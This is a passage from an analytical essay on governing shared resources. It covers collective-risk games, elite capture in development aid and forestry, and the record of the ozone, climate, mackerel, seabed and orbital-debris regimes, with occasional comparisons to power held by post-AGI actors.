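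In 2015 the two countries agreed to keep a strip along their border free of wells and to set up a joint committee to oversee this. No authority above them imposed the agreement. Water moves slowly through such rock, so a well far from the border takes little from the neighbour for a long time, and the strip roughly gives each country its own share. But the agreement does not limit how much either country may pump in total. Like the whalers' customs, it reduces conflict over who gets the resource without settling how long the resource should last.

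Using up a fixed stock is irreversible, but it usually happens gradually, so if Jordan and Saudi Arabia discover in 2040 that they have been pumping too fast, they can still save what remains. Dividing a stock early also makes restraint easier if each owner can keep others away from its share.

### Making up for somebody else

Contributions to a target are interchangeable. In the Hurlstone game with a known threshold of 100 tokens, three of the five players could reach the threshold by contributing 34, 34 and 32 tokens while the other two contributed nothing. The three would finish with 6, 6 and 8 tokens, more than the 4 each would have if nobody contributed. Even at 150 tokens, four generous players could make up for a fifth who gave nothing.

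Groups that miss a target may also get another chance. In a model by Hua, Hui and Liu (2023), *Evolution of conditional cooperation in collective-risk social dilemma with repeated group interactions*, some players defect at first and begin to contribute if the early rounds fail and the risk is high enough. Such players help cooperation survive even at fairly low risk. This works only because players stay in the game after failing in the early rounds.

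Refraining from an irreversible action is a weakest-link problem, so those who refrain cannot compensate for those who don't. A formula in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026) illustrates this. If each defector independently leaves the group a probability ρ of escaping disaster, *d* defectors create a risk of 1 − ρ^*d*. With ρ at 0.8, one defector creates a 20 percent risk and a second adds only 16 points. Persuading nine of ten defectors to stop lowers the risk from 89 percent to 20 percent, but if the last one repeats the act every year, the group has only an 11 percent chance of lasting a decade.

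In the same model, cooperating members can activate protection once enough of them take part. If this protection halves the risk, the chance of lasting a decade rises to about 35 percent. When several powers guard against a defector, one power's extra effort can make up for another's neglect, for example by paying for more inspectors or blocking a shipment that an ally let through. The nine can share that work unevenly and still succeed, but the risk falls to zero only if they can stop the tenth every time or persuade it to stop.

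## Unequal power and the capture of rules by elites

Elite capture is the use of a shared institution by its most powerful members for their own benefit. They may sit on the committee that divides the money, decide which proposals the others can vote on, or know things that the others don't. They may also be able to leave for a friendlier institution when somebody objects. The other members need independent monitors, courts and inspectors to stop them, but in many commons the most powerful members control these institutions.

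### A leader who kept his post

*Monitoring Elite Capture in Community-Driven Development* (Platteau 2004) describes a federation of peasant unions in the Sahel at the end of the twentieth century. Its founder was a young schoolteacher, the son of a local chief. A European development organisation spent two years helping the federation improve its rules and set priorities before funding any projects. Two of the federation's organisers and its accountant then helped the donor discover that the leader had falsified accounts and inflated invoices.

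The donor asked the local committee to punish the leader. Instead, the members re-elected him, the accountant lost his job, and the two organisers were accused of envy. The leader admitted that he had spent a significant part of the money on himself, even though the donor paid him a comfortable salary. He thought he had earned it by creating the federation, and most members agreed, because without him they would have received no aid.

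The federation had elections, checks on its accounts and a committee that could impose sanctions. It would have seemed to satisfy several of Ostrom's design principles, but none of these features restrained a leader the members thought they could not replace.

Platteau models the situation as an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or refuse. Suppose a donor offers a village 100 and the leader proposes to keep 90. If the villagers refuse, the donor withdraws and they get nothing, so they do better by accepting 10. The leader makes the proposal because hardly anyone else in the village knows how to deal with donors.

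Villagers also have good reason to keep quiet about fraud, because the leader can punish them in other parts of their lives and will still be there after the donor leaves in a few years. Rivalry between leaders sometimes exposes fraud, but it also makes it harder for the village to cooperate. Control of information can matter even without fraud, as with Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence.

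Platteau and Gaspart (2003), in *The Risk of Resource Misappropriation in Community-Driven Development*, analyse whether a donor can discipline a local leader by paying in stages and stopping if it detects fraud. The simplest theory predicts that this will fail. The leader has no reason to act honestly after the last payment, so the donor should not make it. The leader then has no reason to act honestly after the second-to-last payment either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The method can work if villagers refuse to accept a smaller share than they got in the previous round, because a leader who treats them fairly at first to pass inspection then has to keep doing so.

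### Who can leave

Staged payments also work only if the leader cannot easily find another donor. When donors compete for villages to help, a leader caught by one donor can go to another, and donors who fear losing a village pay sooner and check less. Platteau reports that local associations in Benin grew into the thousands within a short time, and many existed only to collect aid.

Donors could share a list of dishonest leaders, but detecting and reporting fraud costs money, and a donor's own funders may treat the report as evidence of incompetence. Platteau compares this to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each donor hides its bad experiences and hopes that others will be candid. He therefore wants funders to give donors credit for the fraud they find.

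In Platteau's account, a choice of authorities protects the leader, because he can change donors more easily than the villagers can change leaders. Advocates of polycentric governance, by contrast, often present such a choice as a protection for citizens. A company that could move its data centres between countries might have an advantage like the leader's over the people it affects. Platteau's evidence is one detailed case and a model that he and Gaspart built around it, so it explains how capture can happen but does not show how common it is.

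### Forests before and after decentralisation

In *Elite Capture Risk and Mitigation in Decentralized Forest Governance Regimes*, Persha and Andersson (2014) compared harvests from 56 forests, used by 174 community groups in four countries, before and after governments gave local bodies more power over those forests. Decentralisation led to more local rule-making, but also to a significantly higher risk that elites would take an outsized share of the harvest. The risk was substantially lower where an outside organisation had helped set up the local forest institution.

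Outside organisations may have chosen villages that were easier to work with, so they may not deserve all the credit. The risk of capture also increased with time since decentralisation. If that pattern continued, it would be a serious problem for institutions that had to last through a long reflection.

Existing wealth seems to matter too. *Wealth and the distribution of benefits from tropical forests* (Andersson, Smith and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with 3,929 households in 130 villages in six countries. In villages with more unequal wealth, people felt less secure in their land rights and forest income was more unequal. Richer households took a disproportionately large share of this income. Some of that may be a return on their investment in chainsaws, trucks and hired labour, but Andersson and colleagues think political influence also helps them reach the best parts of the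 forest. Income from outside sources, such as government programmes and charities, often favoured poorer households.

A randomised trial in Sierra Leone gives clearer evidence that committee membership matters. Duchoslav's master's thesis, *Limiting Elite Capture in Community Driven Development* (2013), found less capture in villages where the rules barred local elites from officially managing the project. He measured capture by cash payments that villages budgeted as wages but generally understood to be a tithe.

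### What capture cost in Indonesia

None of these studies shows how much harm capture does. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, estimated this for Indonesian welfare programmes and found less harm than many economists would have expected. They asked 3,998 households in 400 villages who the local leaders were and who was related to those leaders. The leaders included both formal ones, who held government posts, and informal ones, such as teachers and religious figures. They then compared leaders' families with other families at the same level of consumption.

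| Programme | Formal leaders and relatives: difference in chance of receiving it | Informal leaders and relatives: difference | Share of possible welfare gain lost to formal leaders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary cash payments | +4.7 points | −6.6 points | 0.79 points |
| Free health insurance | +8.2 points | −6.4 points | 1.16 points |
| Subsidised rice | +3.2 points | −6.1 points | 0.44 points |

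The last column shows the possible gain from each programme if its benefits had gone to exactly the poorest households. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) found that formal leaders got their advantage when officials handed out the benefits, not when they drew up the lists of intended recipients.

Alatas and colleagues also ran an experiment on a fourth programme, which paid poor families that met conditions such as school attendance. In half the villages, central officials chose the recipients with a test based mainly on what households owned. In the others, residents ranked households from poorest to richest at a meeting. Half of these meetings were open to everyone, and 59 percent of households came. The rest were open only to leaders whom the neighbourhood head had invited, and 15 percent of households came. Even where the meetings were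 closed, leaders' families were no more likely than equally poor families to receive the money. This may be because only about 12 percent of households qualified, and a village leader cannot easily pass for one of the poorest residents.

Eliminating the formal leaders' advantage would have improved the welfare gain by about half a percentage point on average across the four programmes. Collecting better data on who was poor would have improved it by more than 20 times as much. Alatas and colleagues conclude that governments might do better to train local leaders than to exclude them, which seems right for programmes like these.

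The loss was small mainly because the elites were not very rich. They and their relatives made up 15 percent of the population and consumed only 9 percent more than everyone else. About 42 percent of people received benefits, and elites and their relatives were at most 8 percentage points more likely to receive them. These figures imply that capture made the average recipient about 0.3 percent richer than the right recipient would have been. If the elites had consumed ten times as much as everyone else, with the same advantage in receiving benefits, the figure would have been about 25 percent.

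The leaders could also influence only who received rice or insurance, while the central government decided what the programmes offered and how to define poverty. The Indonesian results are therefore good evidence that local elites can administer someone else's rules without much loss, but weak evidence about what happens when elites write the rules.

### Power that the rules do not show

Morrison, Adger and colleagues, in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019), argue that studies of polycentric governance mostly describe its structure and leave power out. When a well-designed system fails, researchers tend to add an explanation such as "the lack of political will". Two systems may have the same number of decision-making centres on paper, while in one of them a single member makes most of the decisions in practice.

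Researchers distinguish between power by design, pragmatic power and framing power. The governance of Australia's Great Barrier Reef has examples of all three. Power by design is the formal authority to make rules, tax and distribute resources. The national government has this authority over the reef and uses legislation and marine planning to require conservation and sustainable use. Pragmatic power belongs to whoever applies the rules from day to day. Officials aligned with industry have used their discretion to avoid applying some rules about threats to the reef.

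Framing power is the ability to influence what people see as the problem. Industry groups, politicians and parts of the media have portrayed the reef's regulators, scientists and campaigners as obstacles to economic growth. Morrison and colleagues argue that this created public support for repealing laws such as those on coastal development and land clearing.

A study of the reef's legislation alone would miss most of this. The three kinds of power also call for different remedies, since a new law does little about officials who ignore the existing one. Likewise, an AI developer with enough influence over what counts as dangerous could comply with every rule about dangerous systems.

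Morrison and colleagues also warn that having many institutions can hide manipulation. Because each institution sees only part of what is happening, the system may keep its structure while its original goal is replaced by another. But they think power can also be used for good. In an international scheme that pays to protect tropical forests, national governments and local elites got around safeguards for indigenous communities, while some local organisations used the same scheme to win those communities more secure land rights. Their article draws on existing case studies and does not measure how often either outcome occurs.

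### Communities with more than one will

Research on capture still tends to treat the people outside the elite as a single group. In *Paradoxes of Participation*, Cleaver used research on water management in sub-Saharan Africa to question the models of institutions and individual behaviour behind participatory projects. In *Moral Ecological Rationality, Institutions and the Management of Common Property Resources*, Cleaver (2000) similarly doubted that theories of rational individuals designing institutions to solve a common problem could explain how people managed communal water in Nkayi District, Zimbabwe. Agrawal (2003) criticised research on the commons for assuming that people govern themselves as sovereign individuals and that property systems are separate from politics.

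A hypothetical village assembly votes to close its forest for five years. Households with their own trees lose little, while landless families lose their only source of firewood. The forest recovers, so a researcher records a success, and the landless families appear in the data only as members of a community that chose to conserve. Many of the cases behind the design principles could include unrecorded losers like these, because Cox and colleagues judged success by how well each community managed its environment.

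States and companies are also internally divided. A government might sincerely promise to hold back while its army or a laboratory it funds prepares an irreversible action. But internal division can also limit capture. *Elite Capture and Forest Governance in India*, a dissertation based on three local governments and a larger dataset, concludes that capture is lower where independent people or groups constantly challenge the elite. Outside programmes that deliberately favour the poor also reduce it.

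### Appeals and captured centres

Supporters of polycentric governance can reply that overlapping authorities remedy capture. A family cheated by a village committee can appeal to a district office or a court, or ask a charity for help, whereas under a single authority it would have nowhere else to go. Persha and Andersson found a lower risk of capture where outside organisations were involved, which supports this argument.

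Handing power to local bodies does not automatically create links between local governments, community organisations, national agencies and charities. *Decentralization and Deforestation* compared municipalities in Peru and Bolivia and found that such links were no more common under decentralised rule. Decentralisation alone had no clear effect on forest cover, but where the links existed, they helped forests more in decentralised settings. The study measured the state of the forest, so its results do not show whether poor households got a fairer share.

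Another reply is that a captured central authority does more damage than a captured district. Dividing a country into districts doesn't reduce the average number of people living under captured rule if each district is as easy to capture as the national government. But people in a captured district can move to a neighbouring one or point to it as proof that things could be better, while people under a captured national government can do neither within the country. This danger would be greatest with a world authority. However, journalists and rival politicians usually watch a central government more closely than a village committee. Economic models do not settle which level is easier to capture.

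Morrison and colleagues suggest that the best degree of centralisation may depend on the problem. Highly decentralised arrangements may work best when people broadly agree on the solution and have roughly equal power, as with pollution from a known pipe. More centralised forms of polycentric governance may be better for new problems, such as climate change, where people agree less and power is very unequal. They propose this as a subject for research and do not claim to have shown it.

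Better evidence would come from comparing similar districts, some with one authority over a resource and some with several. Researchers would need to record each household's share of the resource before and after a reform, along with who appealed, who won and whether anyone enforced the decision. If overlapping authority protects the weak, the elite's share should fall and poor households should win some of the appeals. If it mainly hides manipulation, elites should switch between authorities more than others do, and breaches of the rules should take longer to discover.

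For post-AGI actors, the most convincing case would be one in which the strongest member complied with a ruling against it even though it could have taken the dispute to a friendlier body.

### When the strongest member needs nobody

Inequality does not always harm a commons. If an extra cow in Hardin's pasture earned its owner 100 but did 150 in damage, a herder who owned nine-tenths of the herd would bear 135 of that damage, so he would not add the cow even without a rule. The presence of 19 large producers in West Basin also made an agreement easier to reach. But in both cases, the largest users depended on the resource at least as much as anyone else.

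Inequality is more dangerous when it lets one member do without the others. The Sahelian leader had to offer the villagers something because the donor would not pay without their support. Even with this veto, the villagers got only a small share. Without it they might have got nothing, like the Native Californians when miners divided up the gold fields.

Bargaining theory gives a rough idea of how this works. Suppose two parties can produce 100 together and the weaker one could get 10 on its own. A standard solution gives each party what it could get alone plus half the gain from cooperating.

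| Strong party alone | Gain from cooperating | Strong party receives | Weak party receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 85 | 5 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| 95 | None | 95, without an agreement | 10, without an agreement |

The strong party gets better terms as it becomes more independent, until it has no reason to make an agreement. It may also be able to reduce what the weak party could get alone. If that amount fell from 10 to 0 in the third row, the weak party would receive only 7.5.

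A strong party that depends less on the others also has less reason to keep an agreement. Suppose that breaking it would end the others' cooperation, which is worth 10 a year to the strong party. If the strong party discounts the future at 5 percent a year, that loss is worth 200 today, so it will not break the agreement for a one-time gain of 100. If the others' cooperation is worth only 1 a year, the loss falls to 20 and the strong party gains by breaking the agreement. The threat of exclusion sustains many local commons, but it has little effect on a member who would lose little by being excluded.

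The evidence on elite capture comes from villages, forests and water basins. Successful users mostly needed one another, and capture was worse where wealth was more unequal or outside support was missing. No researcher has observed an actor that could do without everyone else, so applying these findings to post-AGI actors is an inference.

The inference is plausible because AI that could do research, run factories and operate weapons would replace much of the help that powerful people now need from workers, soldiers and allies. But it could be wrong, because even a very advanced actor might need chips or electricity that others control, and several actors of similar strength could still have reason to fear one another. Other actors would have the most leverage over a leading actor while it still needed their factories and markets, but any agreement they won then would have to hold after that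 leverage was gone.

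## The record of global commons: ozone, climate, fisheries, seabed and orbit

Most of the villages, forests and water basins studied so far were under the authority of a state, but the countries that share the ozone layer, the oceans and outer space have no such authority over them. These countries are also very unequal in power and can leave most agreements when they like, which makes them the closest existing parallel to a group of post-AGI actors.

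### What changes with scale

Ostrom derived her design principles from pastures, forests and canals, and they may not apply to the atmosphere. *Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) lists six differences between local and global commons.

| | Local commons | Global commons |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A forest or watershed | Very large regions or the whole planet |
| Users | Tens to a few thousand | Millions to billions |
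| Awareness | Users take the resource on purpose and live off it | Most damage is a by-product that few people notice |
| Interests | Costs and benefits fall mainly within the group | Costs fall on other places and later generations |
| Culture and institutions | Shared | Varied |
| Learning from experience | Feasible | Limited |

The last row matters most for irreversible actions. Törbel and Valencia survived centuries of small mistakes and could learn from them. At global scale, some losses cannot be undone. Stern's examples are species extinction and carbon dioxide emissions, which affect the climate for at least a thousand years. Global systems are also harder to understand than a pasture, and they are changing in ways that make past experience misleading. We also have no other planet to compare with ours, whereas a village can look at how the next valley manages its forest.

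A world of ten post-AGI actors would resemble a village in some of these rows and the planet in others. The ten could negotiate in one room, and each would know what it was doing. But outsiders and later generations would bear much of the harm from an irreversible action, and nobody could learn by trial and error.

Stern thinks most of Ostrom's principles still apply, with changes. He drops the one about clear boundaries, which means little when the resource and its users are worldwide. Billions of users cannot vote on rules, so he asks for meaningful participation by the range of people the rules affect. He thinks monitors should be independent of the largest users, who are best placed to measure the damage but have a reason to under-report it. Higher authorities should supply local groups with knowledge and other resources rather than just leave them alone, and they may have to restrict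 a self-governing district that protects itself by exporting its pollution.

Stern then adds four principles: invest in science, combine scientific analysis with broad deliberation, plan for institutions to adapt, and use several types of institution. These are sensible, but they have less evidence behind them than Ostrom's original principles. Ostrom could compare many successes and failures, while Stern notes that global commons have produced few successes to learn from.

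Ostrom and colleagues had described similar difficulties in 1999, including technological change that pushes people past environmental thresholds before they know it. They also noted that because a treaty binds only the governments that consent to it, a government can hold out for special privileges before joining. If each state independently had a 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all would accept it would be about 60 percent for ten states but less than 0.01 percent for 190. They added that humanity has only one globe to experiment on, so people cannot move elsewhere as they once could after ruining a local resource.

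*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* is more optimistic. It argues that local and global problems have a similar logic, so the principles behind successful cooperation are similar too. The logic does seem to be the same, since states overfish for much the same reason that Hardin's herders overgraze. Whether the remedies also work between states has to be judged from the record.

### Climate policy from many centres

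When Ostrom argued for polycentric climate policy in 2010, she could point to many existing efforts. The mayors of 1,026 American cities had pledged to cut emissions to at least 5 percent below their 1990 level. Ten eastern states had begun auctioning emission permits to power producers, and the European Union's trading scheme covered about 12,000 industrial plants. At Oberlin College, students in dormitories cut their electricity use by 32 percent after receiving feedback, education and incentives. Ostrom argued that cities, firms and households did not have to wait for a treaty, since any treaty would need them to act.

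She was just as specific about the weaknesses. A factory facing a strict law in one place can move, along with its emissions, to a place with a lax one, which economists call leakage. Protecting one forest can raise the price of timber and encourage people to cut down another. Inconsistent policies limit the market for a new clean technology. Certification was often poor. A study of 93 projects that earned carbon credits found that, in most cases, the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge.

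Her most striking example of gaming involves HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories create as a by-product of making refrigerants. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories could earn credits by destroying the gas. The credits could bring in almost twice as much as the refrigerant, and some firms seem to have produced the gas mainly to get paid for destroying it.

The last weakness on her list is free riding, which she called a major problem. She expected reluctant actors to try it under a treaty too, but she still wanted a treaty, and wrote that self-organised polycentric systems "are not a panacea!"

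The results since then are mixed. The world emitted about 33 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2010 and about 38 billion in 2025. Governments adopted a treaty, the Paris Agreement, in 2015, but each one chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The agreement is closer to the network Ostrom described than to the enforceable treaty she thought the world would eventually need.

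In late 2025, the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from projections of 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Keeping every pledge would lower the figure to between 2.3 and 2.5°C. The pledges would bring emissions in 2035 about 15 percent below their 2019 level, but limiting warming to 2°C requires a 35 percent cut. The other members could not stop the United States when it left the agreement for the second time in January 2026 and announced that it would also leave the underlying UN climate convention.

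Part of the improvement supports Ostrom's view that separate policies can add up, although they did not add up to enough. German subsidies and Chinese factories helped cut the cost of solar electricity by about 90 percent after 2010, and every other country could then buy the cheaper panels.

Leakage would be a much worse problem for irreversible actions. If a country cuts emissions by 100 tonnes and 30 of them reappear next door, total emissions still fall by 70 tonnes. But banning a dangerous experiment may not reduce the danger at all if the laboratory moves next door.

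### The ozone treaty and its trade ban

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Countries have phased out nearly 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty set out to eliminate, despite the secret production of CFC-11 in China. A 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if countries keep to the rules, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

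The United States, the largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals, had little reason to cheat on an agreement to cut them. In the 1980s, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion. It put the benefit, mostly from preventing skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined. Such estimates are rough, but even if the agency had overestimated the benefit of acting alone by a factor of fifty, that benefit would still have exceeded the cost. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the leading ones could expect to sell the substitutes.

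Poorer countries had more urgent uses for their money. The treaty gave them an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs. To discourage countries from staying out, the treaty barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members or importing products from them, such as refrigerators, that contained those chemicals.

Such a ban grows stronger as more countries join. Suppose each of twenty countries would save 6 by staying outside but lose 1 in trade for every member. If three countries have joined, a fourth does better to stay out, because it saves 6 and loses only 3. Once seven have joined, an outsider saves 6 and loses 7, so the remaining countries join as well. To get past this point, the Montreal Protocol used the same kind of conditional promise as the pumpers of West Basin. It took effect only once at least eleven countries with two-thirds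 of world consumption had ratified it.

Members also had a selfish reason to impose the ban, because it protected their own companies from competitors that could still use the old, cheaper chemicals. Most sanctions, by contrast, cost the countries that impose them money, so each country is tempted to let others impose them.

The treaty also partly avoids the need for unanimity. A two-thirds majority that includes a majority of both developed and developing countries can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds every member. In practice, members seek consensus, but a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it. Adding a new group of chemicals still requires each country's consent.

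Russia tested the system in 1995, when it told the other members that it would miss its deadline. They restricted its exports of the chemicals and helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. A nuclear power therefore accepted a ruling against it, but Russia was then short of money and had a lot to gain from foreign goodwill. Its compliance is weak evidence of how a government that needs neither would act.

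### Mackerel

The mackerel of the north-east Atlantic remain poorly protected despite good science and rich governments. Six coastal parties share the stock: Norway, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. Russia also fishes it, mainly in international waters. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reports that the coastal parties have struggled to divide the quota and that their combined catches are generally well above the scientific advice.

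The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, produces that advice from egg surveys, trawl surveys, tagged fish and catch records. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) compares the advice with what governments and fishers did.

| Year | Advised catch (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Catch | Excess over advice |
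|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 | 86% |
| 2020 | 922,064 | 1,090,879 | 1,031,828 | 12% |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 1,046,702 | 32% |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 | 21% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (estimate) | 31% |

Catches exceeded the advice every year from 2016 to 2024, by about 2.2 million tonnes in total. That was clearly a large excess for a spawning stock that had fallen to an estimated 2.7 million tonnes by 2025. The stock would not have been the full 2.2 million tonnes larger without it, since many of those fish would have died anyway.

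The fishers were mostly obeying the rules. In seven of those nine years, they caught less than the sum of the quotas their governments had declared. Each government could control its own fleet, but together they openly allowed more fishing than the scientists advised, so better monitoring of boats would not have solved the problem.

The dispute grew worse when the fish spread north and west. Iceland caught 4,222 tonnes in 2006 and 112,286 tonnes in 2008. The Faroese catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. The newcomers thought the fish in their waters entitled them to a larger share, and the older fishing nations did not want to give up theirs. As in California's Central Basin, a party that takes a lot now may also hope its record will strengthen its claim later.

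For 2026, ICES advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes. In November 2025, most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, rejected a European call to follow the advice, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*. Norway, the UK, Iceland and the Faroe Islands then agreed on a limit of 299,010 tonnes, 71 percent above the advice. In their agreement, published in the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*, they noted "with regret" that the six coastal parties had still not agreed on how to share the catch.

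The four gave themselves 79.45 percent of the catch limit, which left about 61,400 tonnes for everyone else. Russia then set its own quota at 67,548 tonnes (The Brussels Times, *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown*, 2026). Together, the five quotas came to 102 percent of the limit, not counting any catch by the European Union or Greenland.

The four governments had an argument for their figure. The Pelagic Advisory Council (PelAC), a European stakeholder body, noted that ICES's own groups had made conflicting recommendations. PelAC (2026) attributes the drop in the advised catch from 299,010 to 174,357 tonnes to a changed assumption about how many young fish would join the stock. ICES had also calculated the risk that in 2027 the stock would be below its danger level, the lowest level that has produced plenty of young fish in the past. The risk was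 39 percent with no fishing, 50 percent with the advised catch, 57 percent with 299,010 tonnes, and 79 percent if catches stayed as high as in 2025. On these figures, the four countries' limit added only a modest risk, provided that everyone kept within it.

Strong (2026), in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, reports that ICES's next assessment put the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes and doubled the advised catch to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. The head of a Scottish industry group said the improvement vindicated the 2026 limit. But Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (2026) describes the stock as still overfished and presents the same advice as an 11 percent cut in catches. The two descriptions can both be right if the cut is relative to the catch expected in 2026, which would then be about 397,000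 tonnes, more than twice the original advice.

The improvement is welcome, but it doesn't show that the decision was sound, because a good result was always fairly likely. ICES estimated that a catch of 299,010 tonnes left a 43 percent chance that the stock would be out of danger in 2027. The same four governments also seem to have planned for more catches above the advice. They asked ICES to study what would happen if catches were consistently 10, 20 or 30 percent above it. In June 2026 they and Greenland asked about allowing some fishing even if the stock was below safe limits, according to ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules* (2026).

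Sanctions came late and fell mainly on Russia, which is not one of the four countries that set the mackerel limit. Since 28 August 2026, NEAFC has capped Russia's mackerel catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes, half a percent of that limit. Ships from other member countries may not refuel or take fish from Russian boats that exceed the cap. Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) adds that the European Union, Britain and Iceland are also closing their ports to Russian vessels that carry more than the cap. The cap covers the waters where Russia has usually caught about 90 percent of its mackerel. But Russia has its own ports and supply ships, and it is too early to tell whether its catch will fall.

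Nobody imposed a comparable penalty on the four governments that set their limit above the advice. The pressure on them comes from customers. World Fishing's *ICES recommends huge quota cuts to Northeast Atlantic mackerel, blue whiting* reports that mackerel from the region lost its certification as sustainable. European supermarkets are asking for a long-term solution, according to Sturgeon (2026) in *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*. In *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*, the Marine Stewardship Council blames "years of political deadlock" for the state of the stock. Pressure from customers may have helped bring about the 2026 cut, but it has not produced an agreement on shares.

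Norway and Russia agreed in October 2026 on how much cod and haddock to catch in the Barents Sea the next year, despite continuing conflicts over fishing grounds and ports (Nilsen, *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*, 2026). Hostility between governments therefore does not explain the failure over mackerel. Norway and Russia have managed their shared fish through a joint commission since the 1970s and long ago settled on equal shares of the cod, after setting some aside for other countries. With fixed shares, they only have to agree each year on the total, while the mackerel countries have to agree on a total as each tries to enlarge its share.

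### The deep seabed and Antarctica

The deep ocean floor holds potato-sized lumps of rock called nodules, which contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. They grow by a few millimetres in a million years, so they are a fixed stock. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, minerals beyond national waters are the common heritage of mankind, and companies need a contract from the International Seabed Authority to mine them. The authority's roughly 170 members have still not agreed on rules for commercial mining. About 40 governments had called for a ban or pause by the end of 2025.

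The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. On 24 April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under the US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. Five days later, a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit. Other subsidiaries of the firm, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, already held exploration contracts from the International Seabed Authority. In January 2026, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration began letting companies apply for exploration and mining rights together.

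A mining company that grew tired of waiting for the International Seabed Authority could apply to the United States instead, much as the Sahelian leader Platteau described could find another donor when one objected. China and the authority's secretary-general objected to the move, and in July 2025 the authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations. The authority can act on a company's contracts, and other countries could refuse to buy the metal, but nobody can make the United States withdraw a permit.

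Any damage from seabed mining would be long-lasting. In 2023, researchers returned to a strip of the Pacific floor where a test machine had collected nodules in 1979 and found the machine's tracks still visible. Some animals had begun to return, but the nodules, on which many species live, will not grow back for millions of years.

Governments spent six years negotiating a convention to regulate mining in Antarctica and finished it in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. By 1991, the Antarctic Treaty countries had agreed to ban all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban took effect in 1998, and no country is known to have broken it. Countries that take part in decisions under the treaty may inspect one another's stations at any time, without permission from any central authority.

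Requiring unanimous consent has helped protect Antarctica's mining ban. Unanimity usually favours whatever happens without an agreement. At sea that is open fishing, so one government can block conservation by refusing to cooperate. In Antarctica the default since 1998 has been the ban, and until 2048 one refusal is enough to keep it. After that, any voting country can call a conference to review the ban, but lifting it would still require broad agreement and binding rules for mining. Unanimity would similarly protect a ban on an irreversible action if rival powers agreed to it before any of them could take that action.

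The ban on Antarctic mining has two weaknesses as a precedent. First, mining under kilometres of ice, far from any market, has never looked profitable, so no government has given up much by accepting the ban. Seabed mining used to look unprofitable as well, and restraint there weakened once governments and companies wanted the metals. Second, a country may withdraw with two years' notice if a future conference agrees to change the ban and the change has not come into force within three years.

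### Orbital debris

A satellite operator gets the full benefit of each launch but shares the risk of collision with everyone else at that altitude. By the end of 2025, about 14,000 working satellites were in orbit, along with more than a million pieces of debris larger than a centimetre. At orbital speed, a fragment of that size can destroy a satellite and create many more fragments.

The risk of collisions in orbit rises faster than the number of objects, because each object can hit any of the others. Doubling the number of objects from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the number of pairs that could collide from about 50 million to about 200 million. In 1978, the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned that collisions could eventually create debris faster than it falls back to Earth.

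A simple model shows why this has a tipping point. Suppose *N* objects share a band of altitudes, the thin air there removes a fraction *r* of them each year, and collisions add *cN*² new ones. Without further launches, the yearly change is

*cN*² − *rN*,

so the debris shrinks when *N* is below *r*/*c* and grows when it is above. If *r* is 1 percent and *c* is one in a million, the threshold is 10,000 objects. At 8,000, the air removes 80 a year and collisions add 64. At 12,000, the air removes 120 and collisions add 144. The European Space Agency thinks that low orbit as a whole is already past this point, meaning that debris would increase even if all launches stopped.

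Whether the damage is reversible depends on altitude. Debris at 500 kilometres usually burns up within years, while debris at 1,000 kilometres can stay for centuries. In 2007, China destroyed one of its own satellites at about 860 kilometres and created more than 3,000 trackable fragments, many of which are still in orbit. Russia carried out a similar test at a lower altitude in 2021, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their capsules. Other governments protested after both tests, but neither country faced a penalty.

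In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a nonbinding UN resolution calling for an end to destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and nine, including Russia and China, voted against. Monitoring is good for large objects, since radars track tens of thousands of them and an explosion is hard to hide. But the countries most able to carry out such tests are also the ones that would have to enforce a ban.

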